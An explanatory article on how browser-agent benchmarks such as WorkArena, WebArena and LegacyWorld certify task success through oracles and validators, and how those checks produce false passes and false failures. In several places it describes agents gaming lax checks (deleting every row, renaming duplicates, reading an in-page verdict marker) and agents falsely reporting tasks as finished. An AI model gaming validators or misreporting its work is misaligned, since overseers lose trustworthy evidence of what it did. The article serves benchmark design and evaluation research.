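# Oracles and validators in browser-based agent benchmarks: how success is certified and how the checks err

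## What the oracle and the validator do in a browser benchmark

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a web browser on someone's behalf, such as ordering a laptop from a company catalogue or filing a support ticket. In current systems, a large language model usually chooses each click and keystroke. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. A benchmark score is normally the share of attempts that this method passed, so errors in the method directly affect the score.

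Some browser benchmarks supply two programs with every task, an oracle and a validator. The oracle is a human-written script that completes the task by controlling the browser. The validator checks the outcome of a run and returns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main examples are WorkArena and its successor WorkArena++, both published in 2024 by researchers at the software company ServiceNow and their academic colleagues.

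In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides if a program's output is correct, which is what the validator does in WorkArena. From here on, "oracle" always means the scripted solution.

### What a web agent observes and how it acts

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that executes an action, receives the current page as an observation, and repeats this until it judges the task complete or runs out of steps. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, 2024), a set of conference slides, gives a minimal example. The prompt contains an instruction to enter "Enola" into a text field and press Submit, along with the page's code and a list of permitted actions. The model responds with two commands, which fill element 14 with the name and click element 15.

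The model can receive the page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the page's underlying code, with its full structure. The accessibility tree is a more compact description that concentrates on the elements a user can interact with, such as buttons and fields. A screenshot shows the visible part of the page. Even after basic cleaning, the HTML of ServiceNow pages runs from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). In one of Enomoto and colleagues' set-ups, the average input per step was 6,720 tokens with the accessibility tree and 56,653 with HTML.

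The format in which a model receives the page has a large effect on its score. On the original WorkArena tasks, Enomoto and colleagues measured 55.8% for GPT-5.1 with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52.4% to 67.0%, and tasks that involve filtering a list accounted for 11.8 of those 14.6 points. The small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. The tasks were the same each time, so a WorkArena score reflects both the model and the page format.

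BrowserGym is the software that connects agents to these tasks. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* presents it as a common environment for many web benchmarks, with shared definitions of what an agent can observe and do. BrowserGym gives every page element an identifier and screen coordinates, and flags whether the element is visible and clickable. The agent also receives the chat with the user, the addresses of the open pages and any error from its last action. It can act on an element by identifier, click at a pair of coordinates or, if the experimenter allows it, run Python code that controls the browser through Playwright, a browser-automation library that the oracles also use.

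### The WorkArena benchmarks

*WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) has 33 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to manage IT requests, staff records, purchases and similar work. The tasks are basic operations: filtering and sorting lists, filling in forms, searching a knowledge base, ordering from a catalogue, reading charts and using menus. Each task is a template that can be filled with different values to create task instances. The 33 templates yield 19,912 instances, about a third of which are list tasks. The usual evaluation protocol draws ten instances per template, so a published score is based on 330 runs.

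*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) added 682 longer tasks by chaining such operations into workflows. Onboarding an employee, for example, means creating a user account, ordering a laptop and assigning the laptop to the new user. Each of the 341 workflows appears at two levels of difficulty, L2 and L3, and the original 33 tasks became level L1. At L2 the agent receives the steps in the chat. At L3 it receives a ticket and may have to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base. In one L2 task, the agent is told to open the list of expense lines, filter it by a given string and delete the duplicates. In the L3 version, it is told only to complete the task, and the ticket links to an article with the rules for managing expenses.

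WorkArena++ also contains 104 deliberately impossible tasks, such as filling in a form field that does not exist. The agent should declare these tasks infeasible and, in some versions, give the reason.

### One run through BrowserGym's four functions

To add a task to BrowserGym, a benchmark builder writes up to four functions: `setup()`, `validate()`, `cheat()` and `teardown()`. The validator is `validate()`, and the oracle is `cheat()`. A task might, for example, ask for a new incident record with specified values in its fields.

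`setup()` logs in, creates any database records the task depends on, and opens the start page. The goal then appears as the first message in the chat, and the agent begins to act.

`validate()` checks whether the agent has reached the goal. For the incident task, it queries the database for records the agent created and compares their values with the requested ones. For other tasks, it checks the current page or the agent's answer in the chat. The function returns a reward, an optional message to the agent and a "done" flag that signals the end of the task. It returns the message and the flag because validation can happen during a run as well as after it. Drouin and colleagues describe feedback on errors ranging from an empty mandatory field to invalid data sent to the database. In the demonstration scripts for ServiceNow's *WorkArena* package, `validate()` now returns a fourth value with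 additional information about the verdict.

The demonstration scripts start a task normally, call `cheat()` to complete it in place of an agent, and pass the resulting page and chat messages to `validate()`. For a WorkArena++ workflow, the script calls `cheat()` once for each subtask, because the long oracles consist of shorter ones joined together. To evaluate an agent, the experimenter replaces the `cheat()` calls with the agent's actions and leaves the validator unchanged.

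`teardown()` removes whatever the run created, so that the next run does not start with a stray incident record in the database.

The agent works through ServiceNow's web pages, as an employee would. The validator can also query the database directly through ServiceNow's programming interfaces, so it does not have to rely on a confirmation message on the screen or on the agent's statement that it has finished.

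### What "certifiable" means

The term "certifiable" comes from the WorkArena++ paper (Boisvert et al.), which applies it to successful completion of every WorkArena task because each task has both an oracle and a validator. The oracle is a human-coded program that solves the task through browser automation, and the validator verifies the solution and returns 0 or 1. WorkArena++ extends this mechanism to its longer tasks. BrowserGym does not require both programs. The `cheat()` method, which implements the oracle, is optional, so a builder can publish a BrowserGym benchmark with validators and no oracles.

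Certifiability in this sense means that a known solution exists and that a program can confirm completion. The program's verdict could still be wrong on some of the runs an agent might produce.

Drouin and colleagues give three purposes for the oracle:

- It shows that the task is feasible. Without this, a score of zero on a task could mean that agents are weak or that nobody could do it.
- It supplies ground truth, meaning worked solutions, for agents that learn.
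- It helps maintainers find tasks that an update to the ServiceNow platform has affected, and adjust them.

In WorkArena++, Boisvert and colleagues also used the oracle to estimate task length. They counted its actions on each task and judged that a limit of 50 steps gave agents the chance to solve most of the tasks they evaluated. An oracle need not be bound by the agent's step limit, so it can complete a task that the agent has too few steps to finish. The original WorkArena experiments allowed only 15 steps, and Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks might need more unless the agent can take several actions per step. Such a task may be infeasible in practice for an agent limited to one action per step, even though the oracle succeeds.

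An oracle can exist for all 33 of WorkArena's templates without anyone having run it on all 19,912 instances. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which assesses several benchmarks against a common list of criteria, recognises that WorkArena's validators read the application's internal state, but marks the benchmark as lacking a comprehensive automated integrity check of all task configurations.

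Human attempts provide separate evidence that the tasks can be done. Boisvert and colleagues gave 15 volunteers, most with little or no experience of ServiceNow, about half an hour of training and had them attempt 98 WorkArena++ instances. The volunteers succeeded on 92 (93.9%). If the validators scored these runs in the same way as the agents' runs, they marked correct work as failed at most six times. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and so few runs failed that the results reveal little about how often validators pass incorrect work.

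### Scores, then and now

In 2024, GPT-4o had the best result on the original WorkArena, at 42.7%, and no model completed any list-filtering task. On WorkArena++, the same GPT-4o agent scored 3.0% at level L2 and 0% at L3.

These numbers are now out of date. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, April 2026) reported 79.7% at L1 and 41.6% at L2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Higher L2 and L3 results had appeared earlier. The Hugging Face user jaiswala listed GPT-5 at 69.4% on L2 and 11.5% on L3 in *new-results*, a batch of leaderboard entries for runs from August 2025.

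| Source | Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 42.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 15 steps at L1, 50 at L2 and L3 |
| jaiswala, 2025 | GPT-5 | 79.1% | 69.4% | 11.5% | 30 steps at L1; L1 and L3 entries marked as departing from the protocol |
| Enomoto and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 73.3% | – | – | HTML, 15 steps |
| Lù and Reddy, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 41.6% | – | L2 on a test split of 185 tasks |

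The rows do not support a ranking of the models. The two highest L1 scores differ by 0.6 points, well within the standard error of about two points. The L2 scores of 69.4% and 41.6% come from different sets of tasks, so the choice of tasks may explain much of the gap.

All of these models are also well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and separate browser benchmark, gives a better idea of how those systems perform. It reports 62.3% for its two best configurations, which ran GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 inside coding agents. Success requires a final reward of 1, so even the best agents have no recorded success on about 38% of tasks. Some of these will be the agent's own failures, but others could be broken tasks or correct work that the validator rejected. The score alone cannot separate them.

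### The four outcomes of a check

A validator's verdict falls into one of four groups. A right pass is a run that did what the task asked and got a reward of 1, and a right fail is a run that did not do what the task asked and got 0. A false pass is a run that got 1 without doing what the task asked, and a false failure is a run that did what the task asked but got 0.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, and people who read the records carefully judge 50 of them correct. The validator's verdicts might compare with theirs as follows (the counts are invented).

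| | Validator returns 1 | Validator returns 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run was correct | 40 right passes | 10 false failures | 50 |
| Run was incorrect | 5 false passes | 45 right fails | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passes that are correct, here 40 out of 45, or 89%. Recall is the share of correct runs that the validator passes, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. False passes lower precision and false failures lower recall. Both errors occur in practice. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites the evaluation study AgentRewardBench as finding that rule-based checks on web tasks often have high rates of false failure.

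In this example the benchmark would report 45% for an agent whose true success rate is 50%. The error looks small because the five false passes cancel half of the ten false failures. They will not always cancel so conveniently. If $s$ is the agent's true success rate, $r$ is the validator's recall and $f$ is the share of incorrect runs that it passes, then the reported score is

$$\text{score} = r s + f(1 - s)$$

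With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, as in the table, an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time scores 17%, and one that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 73%. The validator overstates true success rates below one third and understates those above it. Its precision also depends on the agent, rising from 47% for the weak agent to 99% for the strong one. Precision measured on the agents of 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the same validator's precision on much better agents.

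The formula implies that if $r$ and $f$ are the same for every agent, and $r$ is larger than $f$, errors shrink the differences between agents but don't change their ranking. In the example, a true gap of 40 points becomes a reported gap of 28. But $r$ and $f$ can differ between agents, for instance if one tends to write its answers in a format that the validator does not accept. Two agents might both truly succeed half the time, with $f = 0.1$ for each. If the validator passes 90% of the first agent's correct runs and 70% of the second's, the benchmark will report 50% for the first and 40% for the second.

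## Choosing the evidence the validator reads

A validator that reads only a "record saved" message cannot detect a wrong priority on the record, however careful the comparison. The builder therefore has to decide first what the validator will read. In ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym*, the validator receives only the live page and the chat messages, and has to fetch anything else, such as a database record.

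WorkArena uses different evidence for different tasks. The counts that Drouin and colleagues give for each task type add up as follows.

| Evidence | Task types | Templates | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database records | Forms, catalogue orders | 14 | 8,550 |
| State of a list in the open page | List filters, list sorts | 12 | 6,900 |
| Agent's answer in the chat | Knowledge questions, dashboards | 5 | 2,862 |
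| Page location or logged-in user | Menu navigation, impersonation | 2 | 1,600 |

Because every template gets the same number of runs, about 42% of the runs behind a WorkArena score are validated by checking the database and 36% by checking the page. In WorkArena++, validation inspects both the database and any page the agent has open, according to Boisvert and colleagues. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the page checks when it classifies WorkArena++ as a benchmark that decides success from the final state of the back end, meaning the server and its database.

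### Database records

A REST interface lets a program request data from a server without opening a page. On ServiceNow, a request for a single incident looks like this:

`GET /api/now/table/incident?sysparm_query=sys_id=abc123`

The `sys_id` is the unique identifier that ServiceNow gives each record. The server returns the record's fields, and the validator compares them with the values in the task. For a catalogue order, the validator looks up the order request and checks the items, amounts and specifications.

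The validator also needs the identifier of the record the agent created. Before the agent starts, WorkArena's form tasks replace the page's submit function, `gsftSubmit`, with one that calls `getUniqueValue()` to get the new record's identifier, writes it to the browser's local storage, and then submits the form as usual. The validator can then use the identifier to fetch that record. Without it, the validator would have to search for records that resemble the requested one, and might find an older record or one from another run.

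In WorkArena, a confirmation screen would be poor evidence that an agent filled in a form correctly. A task can require up to 26 fields. Some sit behind tabs, some auto-complete typed text, and the value in one field can hide another or make it required. An agent could accept the wrong auto-complete suggestion, submit the form, and get the same confirmation as an agent that entered every value correctly. The confirmation shows that the server accepted a submission, but usually not which values it stored.

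The stored values can also differ from the ones the agent typed. ServiceNow has a variant of the submit action, `sysverb_insert_and_stay`, that can cause the server to generate fields such as the record's number and discard the number the user entered. A database check will detect that the saved record is wrong, but it will also fail an agent that filled in every field correctly. The builder has to decide whether coping with the platform's behaviour is part of the task.

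A database query covers only the records it names. A validator that fetches only the new incident will not detect that the agent also deleted an old one. The end state also doesn't show how the agent reached it, which is Emelyanov and colleagues' main objection to checks of this kind. If a task requires the agent to consult an article before creating a record, the record alone cannot show that the agent consulted it.

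### The state of the open page

Filtering a list doesn't change the records in the database. When a user filters the incident list to show only high-priority incidents, the browser queries the server and displays the matching records. The filter applies only to the list in that browser page and is lost when the page closes, unless the user saves it. Sorting is similar, since it changes only the order on the screen. A database query could establish which incidents have high priority, but not whether the agent filtered for them.

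WorkArena therefore checks its list tasks in the browser. The agent has to build a filter with one to five conditions, or sort by up to three columns, and the validator checks that the resulting list meets these requirements. ServiceNow's pages contain a list object that JavaScript can access, and ServiceNow documents an `addFilter()` function that adds a single term to the list's query. A validator can use Playwright's `evaluate()` function to run its own JavaScript in the page and read the query and sort order from the list.

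A validator's result can depend on which part of the page it reads. In ServiceNow's filter menu, the agent adds conditions, fills them in, and then has to click "Run". Before that click, the menu contains all the right conditions, but the list still shows every record. A validator that read only the menu would pass an agent that never clicked "Run".

The builder could also have the validator read the displayed rows, which are closer to what a user cares about but can match by accident. If every open incident in a small test database happens to have high priority, a filter for open incidents produces the same rows as a filter for open, high-priority ones. Reading the query avoids these accidental matches, but the validator's comparison rules then have to recognise different queries with the same meaning.

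Page evidence is also easy to lose. If an agent filters the list correctly but returns to the home page before stopping, the only trace of its work is gone. A validator that runs after each action can avoid this by ending the task as soon as the right filter is in place. If the validator runs only at the end, the task instructions should require the agent to leave the list open.

A validator that reads the page needs platform-specific code. Drouin and colleagues describe ServiceNow pages with nested frames and non-standard HTML tags, so even locating a list is not trivial. An update to the user interface can break this code but might leave the database interface unchanged.

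### The address and the logged-in user

One of WorkArena's two menu tasks asks the agent to open a given module through the platform's "All" menu, and the validator checks only that the agent has reached the expected address. The address is better evidence than the menu label because many ServiceNow applications have a module called "Open".

A page's address does not show how the agent reached it. BrowserGym's actions include `goto(url)`, which opens a page directly, so an agent that knew or guessed the address could pass without using the menu. That is a legitimate solution if the task is only to reach the page, but if the purpose is to test menu use, the builder has to remove the action or check other evidence.

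The address also doesn't reflect most of what happens on a page. In the second menu task, an IT support agent impersonates a user, working in the platform as that person to diagnose a problem. The same page could be open before and after the switch, so WorkArena's validator checks which user is logged in.

### The agent's answer

Reading a chart or an article doesn't change the database and usually doesn't change the page, so the natural evidence for these tasks is the agent's answer in the chat. WorkArena's validators compare answers to knowledge questions with a set of acceptable answers, and check answers to dashboard questions for key numbers and chart labels.

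An agent can answer correctly without finding the information in the application, either by guessing or by recalling the fact from training. WorkArena largely avoids this by using invented facts. Its knowledge base has 100 articles that GPT-4 wrote around made-up items, such as "roo918k" as the password to conference room A-561. An agent that returns this string has almost certainly read the article. Correct answers to dashboard questions are weaker evidence, particularly when the question asks which of only a few chart labels has the lowest value.

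The validator also checks the chat for the impossible tasks in WorkArena++. Some versions of these tasks require the agent to name the obstacle, which makes them much harder to pass by giving up early.

An agent's statement that it has finished is far less useful evidence. WebPageBench records this signal separately from the validator's verdict. With GPT-5.6 Luna in the OpenManus agent framework, the agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but the validator confirmed only 59% of them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in another framework, OpenHands, the validator confirmed 87 tasks, but in 18 of those runs the agent never signaled that it had finished. A builder should run the validator on every attempt, whatever the agent reports.

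### WebArena's original checks

Much of the later thinking about evidence comes from WebArena, which predates the WorkArena benchmarks. It has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a copy of the software-development site GitLab. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out to judge whether a run achieved its goal, whereas many earlier benchmarks had compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence. In one task, the agent plans a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and writes it into a repository's README file. The validator reads the repository's contents, so any sequence of clicks that produces the right file can pass.

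The released code had three kinds of check:

- `string_match` compared the agent's answer with a reference. It could require an exact match or certain phrases, or ask a language model whether the two answers were equivalent.
- `url_match` compared the address of the final page with the expected one.
- `program_html` opened a specified page, extracted part of it with a JavaScript selector, and looked for required text.

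The third check could confirm a change to the site's data, but only by reading a rendered page. A new layout could move the text the selector was supposed to find, so the check could fail even if the data was correct.

The string checks were criticised as both too strict and too lenient. Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025), in *UI-CUBE*, object that string matching penalised valid alternative answers, and that the model judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" where the right answer was 63 minutes. Address checks could pass an agent that had not finished its task. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an audited release of the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that should retrieve data but only navigates to the page containing it. The original check passed this agent because it looked only at where the agent had arrived.

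### Recorded network traffic

WebArena Verified keeps the original websites but checks different evidence. Each run produces one file with the agent's structured answer and another that records the traffic between the browser and the server in HAR (HTTP Archive), a standard format for debugging websites. For every request, the recording includes the address, the status of the response and the method, such as GET, which normally fetches data, or POST, which normally submits it.

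The validator has a separate component for each file. In one task, the agent has to open its to-do list on GitLab, and two checks have to pass. The first component checks that the agent reported a navigation task with the status "success", and the second searches the traffic for a visit to `/dashboard/todos`. In a retrieval task about monthly orders, the validator compares the list of months and counts in the structured answer with the expected list.

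The explicit task type catches an agent that navigates when it should have retrieved data, because "navigate" does not match the expected "retrieve". But an agent could also do the work properly, label it with the wrong type, and get 0.

The main advantage of recorded traffic is that the validator does not need the live website. Researchers can score a run months later, and if they find a mistake in a validator, they can correct it and rescore all the old runs. WorkArena's database checks don't allow this, because `teardown()` deletes the record the validator needs. ServiceNow also stores checksums of the evaluation code and task data with each result, so a reader can tell which version of the validator produced a score.

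A recording of traffic is still indirect evidence of a change. It can show that the browser submitted certain values and that the server responded with a success code, but not what the server then stored. If the server replaced the record's number after submission, the recording could still look normal. To check submitted values, the validator has to read the body of the request as well as its address. The recording also won't include a sort or filter that a page carries out entirely in the browser.

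ServiceNow says another benefit is that the check does not depend on page structure, so redesigning a page does not break it. This is true of layout changes, but a site update that changes the addresses of requests would still require new conditions.

### The application's own state object

If a benchmark's builder also writes the application, the validator can read the application's internal data directly. UI-CUBE has 226 tasks, including 40 in imitations of business products such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday. The applications expose their data in a JavaScript object called `window.app_state`. Each task has a `test()` function that inspects either this object or an answer the agent submits, and returns a verdict with a message.

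To check a leave request in the Workday clone, the function selects the submitted requests in the right date range and compares their days with the days the agent was asked to request. For a new task on a project board, it compares the title, assignee, priority and project. It does not read these values from the screen, so cosmetic changes to the interface do not affect the verdict.

Reading the state object gives the validator nearly the precision of a database query and requires no server. However, someone has to write the application. Cristescu and colleagues report 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code for each imitation product, plus 100 to 300 for each task. The method also transfers poorly to real products, where the browser's copy of the data may differ from what the server has saved.

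A validator that runs inside the page can also expose its verdict to the agent. UI-CUBE puts a marker in the page when `test()` runs, and an agent with access to the page's structure can read it to find out whether it has succeeded. A builder who wants the agent to make a single attempt without this feedback should keep the verdict where the agent can't read it.

Some of UI-CUBE's longer tasks require answers in JSON, a strict format for structured data. People without experience of the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but 61.2% of the complex ones, and Cristescu and colleagues list errors in writing JSON by hand as one of several reasons. The lower score therefore partly reflects how well people could produce the evidence, as well as how well they could do the work, though the figures don't separate this effect from the others.

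### Events emitted by the interface

WebPageBench has the application log what happens during the run. Its 152 tasks take place on six imitation websites, for shopping, rail tickets, hotels and similar activities. When the agent adds a product to the basket, the site writes a `basket_add` event with the product's identifier and the quantity. The validator compares this log with a list of required events. The benchmark has 521 such requirements of 19 types, or 3.4 per task on average.

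A task to buy a rail ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg has seven conditions. The log must contain events for the two cities, the date, the train, the economy tariff, the addition to the basket and a successful payment. An agent that buys a ticket at the wrong tariff satisfies six of them and gets a reward of 0. The builder can see from the log which condition failed, but couldn't tell from the reward alone.

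Checking events makes the validator independent of the controls on the page. The hotel site can display its guest counter as a pop-up, a stepper, a drop-down menu or a row of buttons, and each emits the same event. Emelyanov and colleagues use this to create 87 variants of existing tasks, most with one control changed, without changing the instruction or the conditions. A validator that located the control on the page would need new code for each version.

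An event log can also mislead because, unlike an end state, it retains actions the agent later reversed. WebPageBench handles this for quantities by comparing the condition with the last relevant event. An agent that adds two units and then a third fails a task that requires two. For most other conditions, any matching event is enough, so an agent that selected the economy tariff, switched to a more expensive one and then paid could apparently pass, unless the basket event also included the tariff. The validator also does not check the order of events, so the benchmark cannot define a task that depends on order alone.

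As with state objects, the builder needs control of the application. Nobody outside ServiceNow can easily make its pages emit a clean event for every meaningful action, although WorkArena does something similar for one action by replacing the submit function.

### Which evidence settles which task

The table applies when the builder can obtain the evidence in the middle column. Many tasks need evidence from more than one row. In the WorkArena++ expense task, however, the agent uses the filter only to find the duplicates to delete, so the validator can determine success from the remaining database records.

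| Kind of task | Evidence that settles it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a record | The stored record, fetched by its identifier | Confirmation message, values typed in the form |
| Order from a catalogue | The stored order, with items, amounts and options | Confirmation page |
| Delete certain records | A query for both the records that should be gone and those that should remain | The list on the screen |
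| Filter or sort a list | The query or sort order in force in the open page | Database records, conditions typed but not applied |
| Open a particular page | The address of the open page | Menu label |
| Act as another user | The user logged in to the session | Address |
| Answer a question | The answer, compared with a value the agent could not know beforehand | Arrival at the right page |
| Recognise an impossible task | A message that names the obstacle | The absence of any change |
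| Follow required steps | Event log, or recorded traffic if each step sends a request | End state |
| Change data in an imitation application | The application's state object | Text on the rendered page |
| Any task that researchers will rescore later | Saved traffic or events, with the agent's answer | A query to a live site |

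## Writing the conditions for a pass

After choosing the evidence, the builder has to decide exactly which outcomes earn a reward of 1. A simplified version of the WorkArena++ expense task shows how easily this can go wrong. An expense list has five lines with the descriptions A, A, B, B and C, and the agent has to delete duplicates, keeping one line of each description.

If the agent only deletes lines, each of the five lines either stays or goes, so the run can end in $2^5 = 32$ states. A correct end state contains one of the two A lines, one of the two B lines, and the C line, so $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$ of the 32 states are correct.

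### Six ways to write one condition

Suppose the oracle deletes the second A and the second B. The builder might write any of these conditions:

| Condition for a pass | End states accepted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining lines are the ones the oracle leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The lines the oracle deletes are gone | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Three lines remain | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| No two lines share a description | 18 | 4 | 14 |
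| Every original description remains | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| No two lines share a description, and every original description remains | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first condition produces false failures. An agent that always completes the task correctly but picks at random which line of each pair to keep would match the oracle, and so pass, only 25% of the time.

The fourth condition is the most natural translation of "delete duplicates", and it accepts 14 wrong end states. The agent has deleted C in nine of them. In the other five, C remains, but both A lines, both B lines or all four are gone. An agent that selects every row and clicks "Delete" passes, because an empty list has no duplicates. The fifth condition has the opposite fault, since an agent that does nothing passes.

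The validator has to check both conditions because each covers half of the instruction. "Delete duplicates" requires the extra copies to be gone, and "keeping one of each" requires one copy to remain.

### Values and records that must not change

The last condition is exact only if the agent can do nothing but delete lines. A real agent can also edit and create them. It would pass if it renamed the second A to "A (old)" and the second B to "B (old)", because the list would then have no shared descriptions and no missing ones. It would also pass if it deleted all five lines and created three new ones called A, B and C, even though the original dates and amounts would be lost.

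To catch them, the validator needs a copy of the records from before the run. It can then match each surviving line to its original by identifier and compare all the fields. In Python, the whole condition might look like this:

```python
def passes(before, after, others_before, others_after):
    originals = all(before.get(i) == line for i, line in after.items())
    left = sorted(line["description"] for line in after.values())
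    wanted = sorted({line["description"] for line in before.values()})
    return originals and left == wanted and others_before == others_after
```

Here `before` and `after` hold the task's expense lines, indexed by identifier. The first test rejects edited and newly created lines. Comparing `left` with `wanted` checks that each original description appears exactly once.

The last test covers records outside the task. In WorkArena++, the lines to clean up share a tag in their descriptions, such as "#SERIES-0cbf9a92-4", and the list can contain other lines. If there are ten others, a validator that checks only the five tagged lines accepts $4 \times 2^{10} = 4{,}096$ end states, and in all but four of them the agent has deleted a line it should have kept. Comparing `others_before` with `others_after` reduces the number to four. It also catches an agent that hides a duplicate by removing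 its tag, because the edited line then appears among the others.

The condition "nothing else changed" needs exceptions, however. According to ServiceNow's *Delete an expense line* (2025), deleting an expense line also deletes all the expense allocations that the platform generated from it. A validator that required the allocations table to stay the same could fail every correct run in which a deleted line had allocations. The condition should permit the deletion of those allocations and no others. The builder also has to exclude from the check any fields that the platform updates automatically, such as counters and timestamps.

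Some tasks require the agent to leave certain fields empty. In WorkArena++'s scheduling tasks, the agent sets planned start and end dates for a group of change requests. Under the instructions in the knowledge-base article, it must leave the actual start and end dates blank, because those are for work that has begun. A validator that checks only the planned dates would not catch an agent that also filled in the actual dates.

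### More than one right outcome

The number of correct end states depends on the rules and the data. Under the rules in the knowledge-base article that Boisvert and colleagues wrote for the expense task, the agent should keep duplicates that are linked to a task, such as an incident, and delete the rest. If all or none are linked, it should keep the oldest. If the dates are the same, it should keep the most expensive, and if the costs are the same too, it can keep any of them.

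Under these rules, the five-line example has four correct end states only if both pairs tie on everything. If the two A lines have different dates and neither is linked to a task, the agent has to keep the older one, which leaves two correct end states if the other pair still ties. If the rules settle both pairs, only one end state is correct, and comparing the agent's end state with the oracle's gives the right verdict. A builder who tested the validator only on instances without ties would not notice that it rejects correct work on instances with them.

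The rules also don't settle what to do when three lines share a description and two are linked to tasks. The first rule keeps both linked lines. But once the agent has deleted the third, all the remaining duplicates are linked, so the second rule seems to require deleting the newer one. The builder can clarify the article, accept both outcomes, or never generate such an instance.

A benchmark can handle several correct outcomes by listing them. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents on websites while the user's situation changes, gives each task a set of verified goal states and passes a run whose final state matches any one of them. The validator normalises both states before comparing them, keeping the selected items, quantities and required fields, ignoring display order, and converting equivalent package sizes to the requested units. The expense example would need four goal states,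 but a list with ten tied pairs would need 1,024, and a rule like the one in the code would then be easier to write and check.

The scheduling tasks have too many valid answers to list, since a request can often start at many different times. The article instead gives constraints that a validator can test directly. The requests must fit in the allowed period without overlapping, higher-impact requests must come first, and consecutive requests can be at most a day apart, or an hour on a "tight" schedule. High-risk requests must last three days, moderate-risk requests two, and low-risk requests one.

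The builder can also write the instruction so that only one answer is right. In WorkArena++'s chart tasks, the agent has to round up to the next integer, and if several values are equally frequent, it has to use the greatest. Asking for a different output can have the same effect. If two selections of investments give the same maximum return, a validator for the selection has to accept both, but if the agent has to report only the total return, there is one right answer.

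A text answer needs its own list of accepted alternatives. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a customer-satisfaction score of "8.5/10", for which WorkArena also accepts "85%" and "8.5 out of 10". WebArena-Verified instead compares values by type, such as dates with dates. Even an address check can be too strict. The sample validator in BrowserGym's tutorial *Creating a custom task* passes an agent only if the page's address is exactly `https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Eiffel_Tower`. An agent that ended on the same article with `#History` at the end of the address would get 0.

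The condition, whatever form it takes, should follow from the instructions the agent can read. Boisvert and colleagues summarise the offboarding task as deleting the user's hardware and marking the user inactive, but in their knowledge-base article they tell the agent to clear the laptop's "Assigned to" field and delete the user account. These lead to different end states, so a validator based on the summary would fail an agent that followed the article.

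### Comparing the state before and after a run

Benchmarks differ in how much of the state they compare. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business workflow cases, compares the final back end with a "golden" state for each case. The comparison rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, but the agent can take any route to the final state. This is a strong check when only one outcome is right, but in the expense example a single golden state would reject three of the four correct outcomes.

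Newly created records cause another problem. If the server gives them random identifiers, two correct runs never end in identical states. *AgentSkiller* (2026) avoids this by comparing the agent's changes from the initial state with the reference solution's changes. It requires all the reference changes and permits additional operations only if they are valid. Without a check on additional operations, the expense validator would require only that the agent's deletions include the oracle's. This is the second condition in the table, and it would pass an agent that deleted everything.

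*ComplexMCP* (2026) compares the initial state, the target state and the state the agent produced. It counts the required changes and, separately, the elements that the agent changed but should have left alone. With the oracle's result as the target, an agent that deleted the second A, the second B and C would have made both required changes and one harmful one. Other benchmarks don't check for harmful changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its validators would pass an agent that reached the requested state but also created a second record.

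*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the end state of a data-changing task is valid only if the intended change occurred and no unexpected change occurred in the monitored files, database rows or application state. The validator takes a snapshot before the run and another afterwards. If the task is to update a patient's phone number, the validator accepts a change to that field and nothing else. The benchmark's 28 workflows run on Windows desktop software, including a dental practice system and an accounting package, but the same rule would work in a browser.

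LegacyWorld combines this verdict with the agent's own report. A valid success is a reported success with a valid end state, and a valid failure is a run that did not finish but did no damage. An invalid success is a run that the agent wrongly reported as successful, and an invalid failure is one that did not finish and left unwanted changes. Reintjes and colleagues define atomicity as the share of runs that are valid successes or valid failures. With instructions written by experts, six agents had these results, in percent:

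| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 82.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 64.3 |

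GPT-5.4 has perfect atomicity because it completed only one of the 28 tasks and did not change the monitored state in the others. Atomicity is therefore of little use without the success rate. Each agent attempted each task once, so a single run changes a score by 3.6 points, and small differences in the table mean little. Newer models have overtaken these agents.

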